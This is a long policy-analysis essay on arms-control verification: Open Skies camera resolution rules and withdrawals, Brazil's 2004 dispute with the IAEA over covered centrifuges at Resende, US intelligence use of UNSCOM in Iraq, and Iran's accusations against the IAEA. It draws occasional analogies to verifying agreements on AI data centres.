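| Video cameras | 30 cm | A live view during the flight |
| Infrared scanners | 50 cm | Heat, by day or night |
| Radar | 3 m | Large structures, through cloud and darkness |

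All sensors must be commercially available to every member. Infrared was the most revealing of the four sensor types relative to its resolution, because a heat image can show whether equipment is running and how full a fuel tank is. In the first years after the treaty took effect in 2002, members could use infrared only if both sides agreed.

### From painted bars to a flight height

A camera records finer detail when it flies lower, so the treaty's members had to convert the resolution limit, set in centimetres, into a minimum flight height for each camera. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, a joint body that decides by consensus, worked out the method after the treaty was signed.

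The crew flies over a target of black bars painted on a white background. The German version has 19 pairs of bars, from 50 centimetres wide down to 6.25, with each pair about 11 percent narrower than the one before. The aircraft photographs the target at least five times from a known height. Ten inspectors from different countries then study the negatives, and each picks the narrowest pair that he or she can still see as two bars. The organisers discard the highest and lowest estimates and average the other eight. If the contrast in the picture matches an agreed standard, the rule is:

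minimum height = test height × (30 cm ÷ measured resolution)

Suppose inspectors can make out bars 25 centimetres wide in images taken from 2,000 metres. That is sharper than the treaty's 30-centimetre limit, so the camera must be flown at least 2,000 × 30 ÷ 25 = 2,400 metres above the ground.

The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) gives the method for converting a minimum height above ground into an altimeter reading. The crew adds the height of the highest ground on each leg of the route, so a 600-metre hill raises a 2,400-metre minimum to 3,000 metres above sea level. Altimeters measure air pressure and read too low in warm air, so the crew also corrects for temperature. If the air is 10°C warmer than the standard, the crew subtracts 3,000 × 10 ÷ 288, about 104 metres, and flies with the altimeter reading 2,896 metres. Where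 air traffic rules force a rounded altitude, the resolution may differ from 30 centimetres by up to five centimetres.

Photographic analysts usually measure resolution as the width of a bar on a test target plus the gap beside it, but the commission counted only the bar. A treaty resolution of 30 centimetres is therefore about 60 centimetres by the usual measure. Dunay and colleagues report that many participants were disappointed to learn this. At a joint trial in 2001, a German and a French target gave minimum heights that differed by 20 percent because their bars had different spacing.

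Under this rule, an aircraft with a better camera has to fly higher, so it photographs more ground but in no finer detail. Ukraine's aircraft had two camera arrangements that met the same resolution limit. One had a minimum height of 1,073 metres and photographed a strip 2.5 kilometres wide, and the other had a minimum height of 2,993 metres and photographed a strip 7.1 kilometres wide. Flying high is a drawback when there is cloud, so some operators fitted filters that blurred the image, which allowed them to fly lower. Ten countries shared a panoramic camera that normally had to stay at least 3,800 metres up, but could be used from 786 metres with a filter.

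### What the pictures show

Dunay and colleagues reproduce a table of the resolution that analysts need for different tasks. The table uses the ordinary definition of resolution, under which a treaty photograph has a resolution of 0.6 metres.

| Object | To notice it | To tell its general type | To tell the exact model | To describe its parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.06 m |
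| Rockets and artillery | 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 0.15 m | 0.05 m |
| Aircraft | 4.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.15 m |
| Missile sites | 3.0 m | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |

An analyst can therefore tell a tank from a truck in a treaty photograph and count the tanks in a depot. Telling whether they are T-72s would take a resolution about twice as fine, and measuring the gun's calibre would take one ten times as fine. The analyst can identify an aircraft's model because aircraft are larger, but can't study its equipment.

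These thresholds date from the era of film and are only approximate. Observers took overlapping pictures, which show the height and outline of objects and make them easier to identify. Even so, the limit suited the treaty's purpose well. A government worried about a surprise attack needs to know how many tanks are near its border, and it can count them without learning how they work.

### Rules for the flight

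A member that wants to fly must give at least 72 hours' notice. When the aircraft lands, the host checks that the sensors are covered. The crew can remove the covers only from outside the aircraft, so they cannot use the cameras on the way to or from the host country. The host may then inspect the aircraft and its sensors.

The observing state gives the host its route at least 24 hours before take-off. The host may propose changes for reasons such as weather or safety, but the Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that the host cannot deny access to any area, and that the notice gives it time to suspend sensitive exercises. A day is also long enough to move equipment under a roof, so the rules protect mobile equipment better than fixed sites.

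The host's monitors fly on board, including one at each sensor control station. The aircraft may not circle over one point, carry equipment for intercepting signals or transmit its pictures in flight. Both sides watch the crew seal the film, and both receive a copy. Any other member can request one. Moscow had insisted from the start on equal access to the images, and this right helped small states that had no satellites.

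Under the treaty's quotas, the United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Germany had to accept up to 12. Members flew far fewer at first. In the opening period, the United States took eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and Russia took four over the United States.

### The quarrel over digital cameras

In 1992 Western governments wanted the treaty to allow a broad class of electronic image sensors. Russia objected, and the negotiators settled on video cameras but left room to add other types later. Two decades later, the positions had reversed. Russia was moving from film to digital cameras, and from 2014 some American officials and members of Congress opposed their use over the United States. In 2016 Russia asked for approval to fit digital cameras to its Tu-154 observation aircraft.

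The resolution limit had not changed, but senior American officers argued that Russia could now learn more because digital images gave it more data and more ways to process that data after a flight. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Russia was building up a valuable picture of American infrastructure, bases and ports. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) also gives the counterargument that digital sensors replaced film without adding any new capability. The United States was also preparing to switch to digital sensors, according to Teledyne Imaging, a maker of digital cameras.

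Both arguments have some force. A resolution limit sets the smallest object an analyst can make out, but not how much ground the analyst can search. A strip three kilometres wide and 1,000 kilometres long, at 30 centimetres to the pixel, contains about 33 billion pixels. People with magnifiers would examine the parts they already thought important, whereas software could compare the whole strip with pictures from an earlier flight. But Russia could also have scanned its film, so digital cameras mainly made the work faster and cheaper.

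Members promised to use the images only for the treaty's purposes, but they had no way to check what happened to a copy once it reached an intelligence office. A country whose AI data centre is monitored by a device that reports one permitted number a day would have a similar problem if the inspector could combine a year of reports.

### Two withdrawals

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and did so that November. Its main complaint was that Russia was denying access. Russia had capped the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, and refused flights near Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. Russia treats the two regions as independent states, and the treaty keeps observers 10 kilometres from the border of any state that is not a member. Georgia responded by opposing Russian flights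 over its own territory. Because members allocate quotas by consensus, the dispute halted flights in 2018.

Russia announced in January 2021 that it would begin to withdraw too, but indicated that it could reverse the decision if the United States was willing to return, according to the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies in the Arctic* (2021). The United States declined, Russia left that December, and neither country has rejoined. The treaty continues among the remaining members, mostly European states and Canada, but almost all of them had wanted to fly over Russia when they first divided up the flights.

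### Whether satellites made the flights pointless

Critics of the treaty argued that governments could buy similar images from satellite companies, which was only partly true at first. In 2004 the best commercial satellites had a resolution of 60 centimetres, and Dunay and colleagues estimated that matching the treaty's infrared limit from space would need a mirror at least five metres wide. Since the mid-2010s, however, companies have sold visible-light images at about 30 centimetres, roughly the treaty standard. Aircraft kept some advantages, such as flying below cloud, but a member could use them only a few times a year.

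Shared images also had an advantage that satellites do not easily replace. Two governments that had watched the same film come out of the camera, and each held a copy, could not plausibly accuse each other of forging it. Treaty members had a right to their copies, whereas a buyer of satellite images depends on a company and the government that licenses it. The value of this was mostly diplomatic, because members could use the images to raise concerns with each other but could not freely publish them. A government trying to persuade the public would have found a commercial image more useful.

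The benefits also differed greatly between members, even though the same limit applied to everyone's cameras. Russia considered the treaty's images particularly valuable because its satellites captured less detail than American ones. The United States had little to gain from the images because its own satellites could take better ones, so its case for staying rested largely on the flights' value to its allies. The United States, which learned the least from the images, was the first member to leave.

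The right to share images became a problem for Russia after the United States left the treaty. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass their images to Washington. Moscow asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not, and gave the lack of a satisfactory answer as one of its reasons for withdrawing.

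## Brazil's covered centrifuges at Resende

Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant have to walk among machines that are secret. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges in its new plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, and then spent most of the year arguing with the IAEA about how much inspectors needed to see.

### What a centrifuge does

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need between 3 and 5 percent. To raise the share, a centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed in a tall cylinder called a rotor. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, so the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators pipe many of them together into a cascade, where each stage adds to the enrichment. If operators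 rearrange the pipes, the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to about 90 percent, the level used in bombs.

The rotor's material, speed and bearings largely determine how much gas a machine can process and how long it lasts. A competitor could use those details to cut its costs, and a government seeking a bomb could use them to build a hidden plant. The second danger was in the news in 2004, when the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

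### Two hours' notice

Six countries with centrifuge technology agreed on inspection rules for centrifuge plants with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, between 1980 and 1983. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes the resulting inspections. Inspectors check records and measure cylinders of gas outside the cascade halls 12 to 15 times a year. They also enter the halls four to 12 times a year, sometimes without warning, under a practice called limited-frequency unannounced access. The operator must let them in within two hours, which leaves little time to put rearranged pipes back.

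The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for builders and operators, explains that inspectors in the hall look for extra points for feeding or withdrawing gas, undeclared pipes, and changes to the layout. They can do this without seeing the rotor. The guide recommends agreed walking routes that show inspectors the pipes but keep the proprietary parts out of sight. It accepts curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of a location would not protect the secret adequately.

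Brazil reportedly feared that two hours' notice of an inspection would not be enough time to cover its centrifuges. If a hall held 1,000 centrifuges and a worker needed two minutes to cover each, the job would take about 33 hours of labour, or 17 people working for the full two hours. An operator who expects surprise visits will therefore prefer covers that stay on all the time. Short notice makes cheating harder, but it also encourages the host to hide more of its equipment permanently.

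### From the first panels to a deal

Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004), an AFP report, dates Brazil's first refusals to February and March 2004, while the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* dates the dispute from April. The plant was still under construction. Morrison writes in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* that panels hid both the rotors and their casings. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*, Brazil offered instead to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the area around it.

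Those tests would have shown whether declared uranium was missing, but not whether Brazil had rearranged the cascades or was running undeclared uranium through them. The same limitation would affect an inspector who checked only the inputs and outputs of an AI cluster. The IAEA asked to see the centrifuges, as it did at enrichment plants elsewhere.

Both sides could cite the safeguards agreement that Brazil and Argentina signed with the IAEA in 1991. Like the IAEA's model agreement, it protected the host's secrets but also gave the agency the right to do what was necessary to verify peaceful use. Brazil added that inspectors had previously accepted covers on its centrifuges. Critics replied that those centrifuges were in a small pilot plant, and that a commercial plant would process so much uranium that a diversion might go unnoticed.

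On 18 October Odair Dias Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, announced that the IAEA no longer insisted on complete access. Three inspectors, from the United States, France and South Africa, visited the next day. They saw pipes, valves and connections, but panels hid the centrifuge casings. Inspectors returned on 16 November, and on 25 November the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. He told reporters that it would allow "credible inspections" and protect Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*.

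The IAEA had some leverage because Brazil wanted the agency's approval before putting uranium gas into the plant, and each month of argument delayed the start of production. Brazil had leverage too, because the IAEA was trying to get Iran to accept inspections and did not want a second long dispute about enrichment.

### What the settlement could catch

The terms are confidential, so the public knows them only through press reports. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. A new casing could presumably hide the bearing inside the machine, so inspectors could view the hall without panels in the way. Morrison cites a report that Brazil also agreed to make its existing panels smaller. The IAEA gained additional surveillance where gas enters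 and leaves the cascades.

| What an operator might do | What could reveal it | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Remove declared uranium | Weighing and sampling cylinders | Amounts within the measurement error |
| Enrich above the declared level | A view of pipes and valves, and dust samples | A change behind a panel, until samples or a later visit reveal it |
| Process undeclared uranium | Cameras and surprise visits at the feed and withdrawal points | A short run between visits that the cameras miss |
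| Enrich uranium at a secret second plant | Nothing in the Resende arrangement | The whole operation |

Inspectors at all centrifuge plants had trouble with undeclared uranium. Boyer and colleagues note that the 1983 rules did not deal with it and that the IAEA still had no specific measure against it in 2006. They proposed a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator records each cylinder when it is connected. Inspectors arriving at random can compare the record with the cylinders on the floor, so the operator has to commit to the entries before knowing whether anyone will check them.

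They also calculated how many visits this would take. Their example is a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the industry's measure of enrichment. Its operator has understated that capacity by 20 percent and uses the hidden part for undeclared uranium. It would take 19 days to produce 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched form, the amount whose diversion the IAEA aims to detect within a year with a probability of 50 percent. The operator avoids the two weeks of the annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days, so the chance that at least one of r random visits falls within the 19 days is:

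1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

At the plant in the example, thirteen visits raise the chance that at least one falls during the cheating to just above 50 percent. Resende was to have roughly a tenth of that plant's capacity, enough to fuel one large reactor. The same cheating would take about 184 days there, so one random visit would have a 52 percent chance of falling within that period, and two visits would have a 77 percent chance that at least one did. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise an undeclared cylinder whenever one is connected, so cameras have to record any attempt to remove it during the two hours' notice before a visit.

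The covers on the bearings make almost no difference to this calculation, because the evidence is at the cylinder stations. They might make it harder to tell whether the operator had understated the plant's capacity, which an inspector who knew the centrifuge design could judge. But critics of the 1983 rules had already complained that the IAEA did not verify the capacity of individual centrifuges at any plant. By 2004 the agency's weakness was in detecting undeclared uranium, and the extra surveillance at Resende addressed that more directly than seeing the bearings would have.

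### Why Brazil covered its machines

Brazil said it was protecting a commercial secret. Its officials said its centrifuges were up to 30 percent more efficient than existing machines, though Morrison gives the claim as 25 percent. The advantage supposedly came from magnetic bearings that kept the rotor from touching anything solid. Squassoni and Fite report that the design used two such bearings instead of the usual one. Some critics said Urenco, the European enrichment company, had tried a similar approach and abandoned it as inefficient. Nobody outside Brazil could check the efficiency claim because Brazil kept the technology secret.

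Brazil expected to save between $10 million and $12 million a year on fuel from a plant that cost about $180 million, and did not plan exports before 2015. That is a weak business case, but a government may still want to protect a technology for prestige or future sales. The secret also had military value, because the navy had designed the centrifuges and wanted them for a submarine programme.

Others suspected that Brazil was hiding the origin of the design, which was rumoured to have come from Urenco or Pakistan. David Albright, a physicist and former inspector, alleged that Germans had helped Brazil with an earlier centrifuge, and one researcher found that Brazil had secretly imported a German lathe for making centrifuge parts. That is reasonable evidence of foreign help in the 1980s, but it does not show that the machines at Resende were copies. The suggestion of a link to Khan rests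 on much weaker evidence, a Brazilian newspaper's report that Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, had said IAEA officials were speculating about one. A Brazilian scientist called the allegation absurd.

Resentment of rules it considered unequal probably hardened Brazil's position. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed barring countries that did not already have enrichment plants from acquiring them, a proposal Brazilian diplomats called discriminatory. Brazil had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the understanding that it would not have to accept more safeguards than it already had. But Brazil says it had already used covers at its pilot plant, and if that is right, resentment of Bush's proposal cannot explain why it used them.

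Equal treatment could also count against Brazil. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, the countries that wrote the 1983 rules concluded that unannounced access should apply equally to everyone with the technology. Brazil did not help write those rules, but the European plants had to admit inspectors under them. European operators were sometimes difficult too. Squassoni and Fite mention a leaked IAEA memorandum about the agency's problems introducing new verification equipment at Urenco's plants.

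Brazil showed the pipes once it could keep the bearings covered, which is consistent with protecting a real trade secret. It is equally consistent with hiding a borrowed design. The IAEA did not have to decide which explanation was true, because its task was to establish what Brazil did with its uranium. That made agreement easier but left the suspicions about the design's origin unresolved.

Critics also warned that Iran could ask for the same concession. When a reporter raised the comparison in 2006, the White House spokesman, Scott McClellan, said that the difference was "one of trust", according to the Mail & Guardian. An inspection body cannot easily write that difference into a general rule.

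### Inspectors from the neighbouring rival

A second set of inspectors was already monitoring Brazil. Its military government had run a secret enrichment programme from 1979, partly out of rivalry with Argentina, which had its own. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their leaders began to show each other their plants. In 1988 Brazil invited the Argentine president, Raúl Alfonsín, to tour its pilot enrichment plant at Aramar.

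In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Brazilian inspectors check Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. Each country thus inspects a neighbour it once feared, and has a reason to treat visiting inspectors as it wants its own treated. Peixoto (2010) also points out in *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, a presentation for ABACC, that the system draws on the best specialists in both countries.

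ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their visits and share equipment but reach separate conclusions. Peixoto suggested that ABACC could eventually represent the IAEA in some of its work, leaving the IAEA to assess ABACC's system. The 2004 dispute shows why the IAEA might hesitate to agree. Brazil cited its arrangement with Argentina as a further check on its programme, and ABACC officials took part in the October visit, but the IAEA still wanted to see the hall. By then Argentina and Brazil had stopped competing for a bomb and were both resisting new international limits on enrichment, so they may have shared an interest in limiting what outsiders could ask of them, even while watching each other closely.

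ABACC and the IAEA still inspect together. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records unannounced and short-notice random visits among their joint inspections, and says that ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. In December 2025 ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, with the practical part at Resende.

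### More cascades and a submarine

Brazil opened the plant in 2006 and completed its first phase in November 2022, when it started the tenth cascade. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the plant could then meet 70 percent of Angra 1's demand for enriched uranium. Angra 1 is one of Brazil's two power reactors. A second phase of 30 cascades is meant to supply both reactors by 2033 and a third reactor, still unfinished, by 2037.

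A larger plant can produce a worrying quantity of undeclared uranium faster, so it needs either more random visits or more monitoring equipment. Georges Besse II in France, one of the world's largest plants, relies on monitoring equipment. Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues describe the system, which the IAEA has used there since November 2020, in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*. Scales under the cylinders send their readings to the inspectors' servers every ten minutes, and software checks that the uranium going in matches the uranium coming out. The parties chose that interval because more frequent readings could reveal how the centrifuges perform. A one-way link stops malicious code from passing back into the plant.

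The IAEA cut its inspection days at the French plant by 60 percent but kept unannounced visits to the cascade hall, partly because inspectors need to confirm that the operator's data are genuine. Inspectors still need to look at the pipes there, even though the plant has much better monitoring than Resende had in 2004.

Kassenova, Florentino and Spektor, who interviewed Brazilian officials and visited the plants, found that at the end of 2019 Brazil still declined to sign the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access. Officials said that the nuclear powers had not disarmed enough and that more intrusive inspections would expose Brazil to industrial espionage. Safeguards experts replied that there had been no case of an IAEA inspector leaking proprietary information. That record is reassuring but not conclusive, because a company may never learn how a competitor got an idea.

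The navy's planned nuclear submarine will raise a harder problem. Safeguards agreements let a state use nuclear material for non-explosive military purposes, including naval propulsion. Brazil and the IAEA would need special procedures for the fuel, because an ordinary inspection could reveal how the reactor performs, and inspectors cannot follow a submarine whose position is secret. In 2019 a working group in the Brazilian navy was still discussing the options.

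Kassenova and colleagues describe a submarine reactor with 21 fuel assemblies, each holding 146 kilograms of uranium oxide, and navy officials told them that the fuel would be enriched to 4.3 percent. That comes to about 116 kilograms of uranium-235, one and a half times the amount whose diversion the IAEA aims to detect. At Resende, inspectors could give up seeing the bearings because they could still weigh the uranium entering and leaving the centrifuges. Once the fuel is sealed inside a submarine at sea, they could be unable to weigh it for years.

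## Inspection and espionage in Iraq and Iran

Iraq, like Brazil, objected that inspections could serve as cover for spying, and in its case American officials eventually admitted part of the charge.

### An inspectorate on loan

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, under the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq was to declare what it had, and inspectors would check the declarations, supervise the destruction of weapons and then monitor factories that could restart the work. They had the right to go anywhere at any time. But according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, the Council also promised to respect Iraq's sovereignty, which gave Iraq grounds to argue for limits.

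UNSCOM started without an approved budget or permanent posts. Governments chose and paid almost all its headquarters staff and inspectors, gave it money, and lent it aircraft and instruments. It also needed specialists who had produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and few countries had them. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy head, recalls that the first staff had no maps of Iraq. The United States supplied maps, briefings and a U-2 spy plane. Duelfer was on loan from the State Department, and his colleagues saw him as a link to Washington.

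From 1996, UNSCOM had steadier funding because it received 0.8 percent of Iraqi oil revenue. By then its monitoring network already depended on American technicians. The network grew to cover more than 300 Iraqi sites with cameras and other equipment. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

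### Listening with permission

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large store of documents, from which UNSCOM concluded that it had missed a great deal. Its inspectors began to investigate Iraq's methods of concealment as well as what it was hiding.

The Iraqi units that concealed weapons material also guarded Saddam, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who intercepted their messages to find weapons would therefore also learn about Saddam's security. This was especially dangerous to Iraq because the United States wanted to remove him.

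Scott Ritter, an American inspector, obtained radio scanners from Israel, and Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, approved their use in 1996. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a Washington Post report that inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The decoded messages came too late to help an inspection under way, but they showed how Iraq warned its facilities and moved material. According to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), 99 percent of what the British listened to was useless.

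In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic monitors that sent the signals to its National Security Agency (NSA). American officials said this protected inspectors from being caught with the equipment. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to gain control of the intelligence. The NSA gave UNSCOM only partial transcripts, and only Duelfer and Richard Butler, Ekeus's successor, could see them. UNSCOM could not tell what it was missing, and its officials grew so suspicious that Washington arranged for them to inspect raw material at the NSA's headquarters.

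In January 1999 American officials confirmed the operation to the press. They admitted keeping some material, including information that might help to destabilise Saddam's government, but said it had been of little value. They maintained the operation's purpose had always been to help UNSCOM.

### Antennas in the camera relays

Gellman (1999) reported a second operation in the Washington Post that March, based on unnamed American officials and documents describing classified work. According to his report, the technicians who built UNSCOM's camera relays were American intelligence operatives, who hid antennas in the relay stations and placed some of the stations near important links in the Iraqi army's microwave network. Microwave signals travel in narrow beams between hilltops, so aircraft and satellites struggle to pick them up. The antennas intercepted ordinary military traffic between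 commanders and their troops, which had little to do with banned weapons.

According to Gellman's sources, Washington deliberately did not tell Ekeus or Butler, because it did not want its access to depend on a multinational body. The sources said the CIA did inform Duelfer, who did not respond to Gellman's calls. Officials had considered how discovery could damage international arms control and judged the risk worth taking.

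The operation left some traces. UNSCOM technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission when American U-2s passed overhead. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's offices. Britain intercepted the agent's message and asked the NSA for an explanation, but received none.

Ekeus doubted the story because, he said, Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and would have found anything that did not belong. Government spokesmen declined to repeat their earlier denials, which is suggestive but does not confirm the story about the antennas, since they might have refused to discuss any intelligence operation.

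| Activity | Evidence | What American officials said | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' scanners, 1996–97 | Ekeus approved them | Confirmed | How much Washington gained from the surplus |
| Automatic monitors, from March 1998 | American and UN officials described them | Confirmed, including that Washington kept some material | Why the United States took over, and whether UNSCOM received everything relevant |
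| Antennas in the camera relays | Unnamed officials and classified documents | No comment | Whether they existed as described |
| CIA help to coup plotters through inspections | Claims by Ritter and later writers | Denied using UNSCOM intelligence for regime change | Whether any inspection helped a plot |

The last claim has the weakest support. In his 1999 memoir, Ritter wrote that CIA paramilitary officers served on inspection teams and that one team was in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 (Shenon 1999, *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years*). CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that Ritter thought the team might have organised the coup, but did not prove all his claims; the team's presence alone does not show that it took part.

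Ekeus later became more critical. In The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*, he accuses the United States of trying to use inspections to learn about Iraq's security services, its conventional forces and Saddam's whereabouts. He does not make clear which incidents happened under him and which under Butler. In 1991 he had already had to stop American team leaders from reporting their findings directly to Washington.

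### Hiding weapons or hiding the president

Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam. Inspectors met most of the obstruction at his palaces and at the Special Security Organization, which hid weapons material and also protected him. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving inspectors more access would endanger the regime.

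In the early years, Iraq clearly blocked inspectors because it had weapons work to hide. The Arms Control Association notes that Iraq denied having any biological weapons programme for four years. Iraq also concealed banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, and destroyed many weapons without witnesses or full records, so inspectors could not later confirm what had been destroyed. In November 1995 Jordan intercepted missile guidance parts on their way to Iraq.

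Coe and Vaynman's explanation is stronger for the later years, when Iraq had little left to hide. Duelfer's account of the 1998 dispute over the palaces also supports it. He said UNSCOM did not expect to find weapons there but could not accept the principle that Iraq might close places to inspectors. UNSCOM would have learned little about weapons from the palace visits, but a good deal about how to reach Saddam.

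But Coe and Vaynman go too far in claiming that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections without this security risk. Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and fear for Saddam's safety does not explain why it imported guidance parts. Iraqi officials also doubted that Washington would ever agree to lift the oil embargo, however much Iraq disclosed. A government that expects no reward for compliance has less reason to accept intrusive inspection, even if the inspectors are honest.

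In June 1996 Ekeus tried a form of managed access. When Iraq declared a site sensitive, inspectors would watch the perimeter while a senior Iraqi official travelled there, which was expected to take about an hour and a half around Baghdad. A limited number of inspectors could then enter and stay as long as they needed. Ekeus thought this was the best arrangement he could get. Duelfer thought it gave up the right to immediate access and weakened support in the Security Council for forcing Iraq to comply. The delay was long enough to move documents or small components, so the compromise protected Saddam's security but made verification less effective.

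### Intelligence in, nothing out

UNSCOM withdrew from Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. The press reports a few weeks later further damaged its credibility. Butler told associates that if the allegations were true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers". In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose design followed much of an expert panel's advice.

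| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Governments lent and paid them | The UN employed them on fixed-term contracts |
| Equipment | Mostly from supporting governments | Mostly its own |
| Sample analysis | Outside teams | A screening laboratory and a network of reference laboratories |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors; others learned on the job | Several weeks for every inspector |

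According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the panel also advised that the relationship with intelligence providers should be "one-way only", meaning that governments could pass tips to the inspectors but would receive nothing in return. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, threatened to dismiss anyone caught spying. The Mail & Guardian reported that his 270 staff came from 44 countries, that a tenth were American, and that only a quarter came from UNSCOM.

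These changes had drawbacks. UNMOVIC turned away some experienced inspectors and took more than two years to begin inspections. The Institute for Science and International Security supported Blix's insistence on independence but argued that a ban on sharing information with governments would weaken inspections. For instance, inspectors who find a foreign machine in a weapons plant need to ask the supplier's government who bought it and what else was in the order, which reveals what they have found. A workable rule would let inspectors disclose the details needed for a particular enquiry and require them to record each disclosure.

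UNMOVIC still borrowed a few specialists from governments, including communications staff. If Gellman's report is right, the United States had used UNSCOM's communications work as cover. Changing who pays an inspector does not make the equipment safe, so under an AI agreement the inspectorate and the host would both need to check any monitoring device that sends data out of a data centre, whichever government supplied it.

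UNMOVIC had been inspecting in Iraq for less than four months when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, which was too short a time to show whether Iraq would have continued to trust the new arrangement. Staffing rules also could not change the fact that the United States, whose forces were gathering nearby, was both a leading supporter of inspections and a threat to the Iraqi government.

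### Iran's case against the IAEA

Iran has accused the IAEA of helping its enemies to identify nuclear scientists and attack its facilities. In January 2012 a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iranian diplomats said that he had recently met IAEA inspectors and suggested that the UN had leaked information about scientists. That September Fereydoun Abbasi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation and a survivor of a bombing, told the IAEA's annual conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He said that explosives had cut power lines serving the Fordow enrichment plant in August, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning.

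The timing is weak evidence. Unannounced visits were a normal part of the agency's work in Iran, and a visit after an explosion does not show that the inspectors knew of it in advance. Iran's enemies also had other sources of names. In 2007 the Security Council publicly named Abbasi and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist assassinated in 2020, when it imposed sanctions on them. Less prominent people such as Ahmadi Roshan were not on that list, so it does not explain how the killers identified them.

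In June 2025 Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents and claimed these showed the IAEA passing scientists' names to Israel. The agency denies giving confidential information to Iran's enemies. The documents came from a party to the dispute, and outsiders could not authenticate them from the copies alone. They are therefore much weaker evidence than the admissions in the Iraqi case, where American officials confirmed their own government's operation.

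Even with no spies on its staff, the IAEA would give Iran's adversaries useful information. It reports to its member governments, including the United States and Israel, on how much enriched uranium Iran holds and which plants produce it. Journalists regularly obtain these restricted reports soon after the agency circulates them. An AI inspectorate that sent its members a list of data centres with their locations and computing capacity would create a similar risk, because the list could reassure a rival but also help it plan an attack.

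On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and scientists the next day, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iranian officials said the agency had prepared the ground for the attacks. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, denied this and said inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The board's vote shows that governments used the agency's findings as intended, but it is not evidence that inspectors secretly passed on targets.

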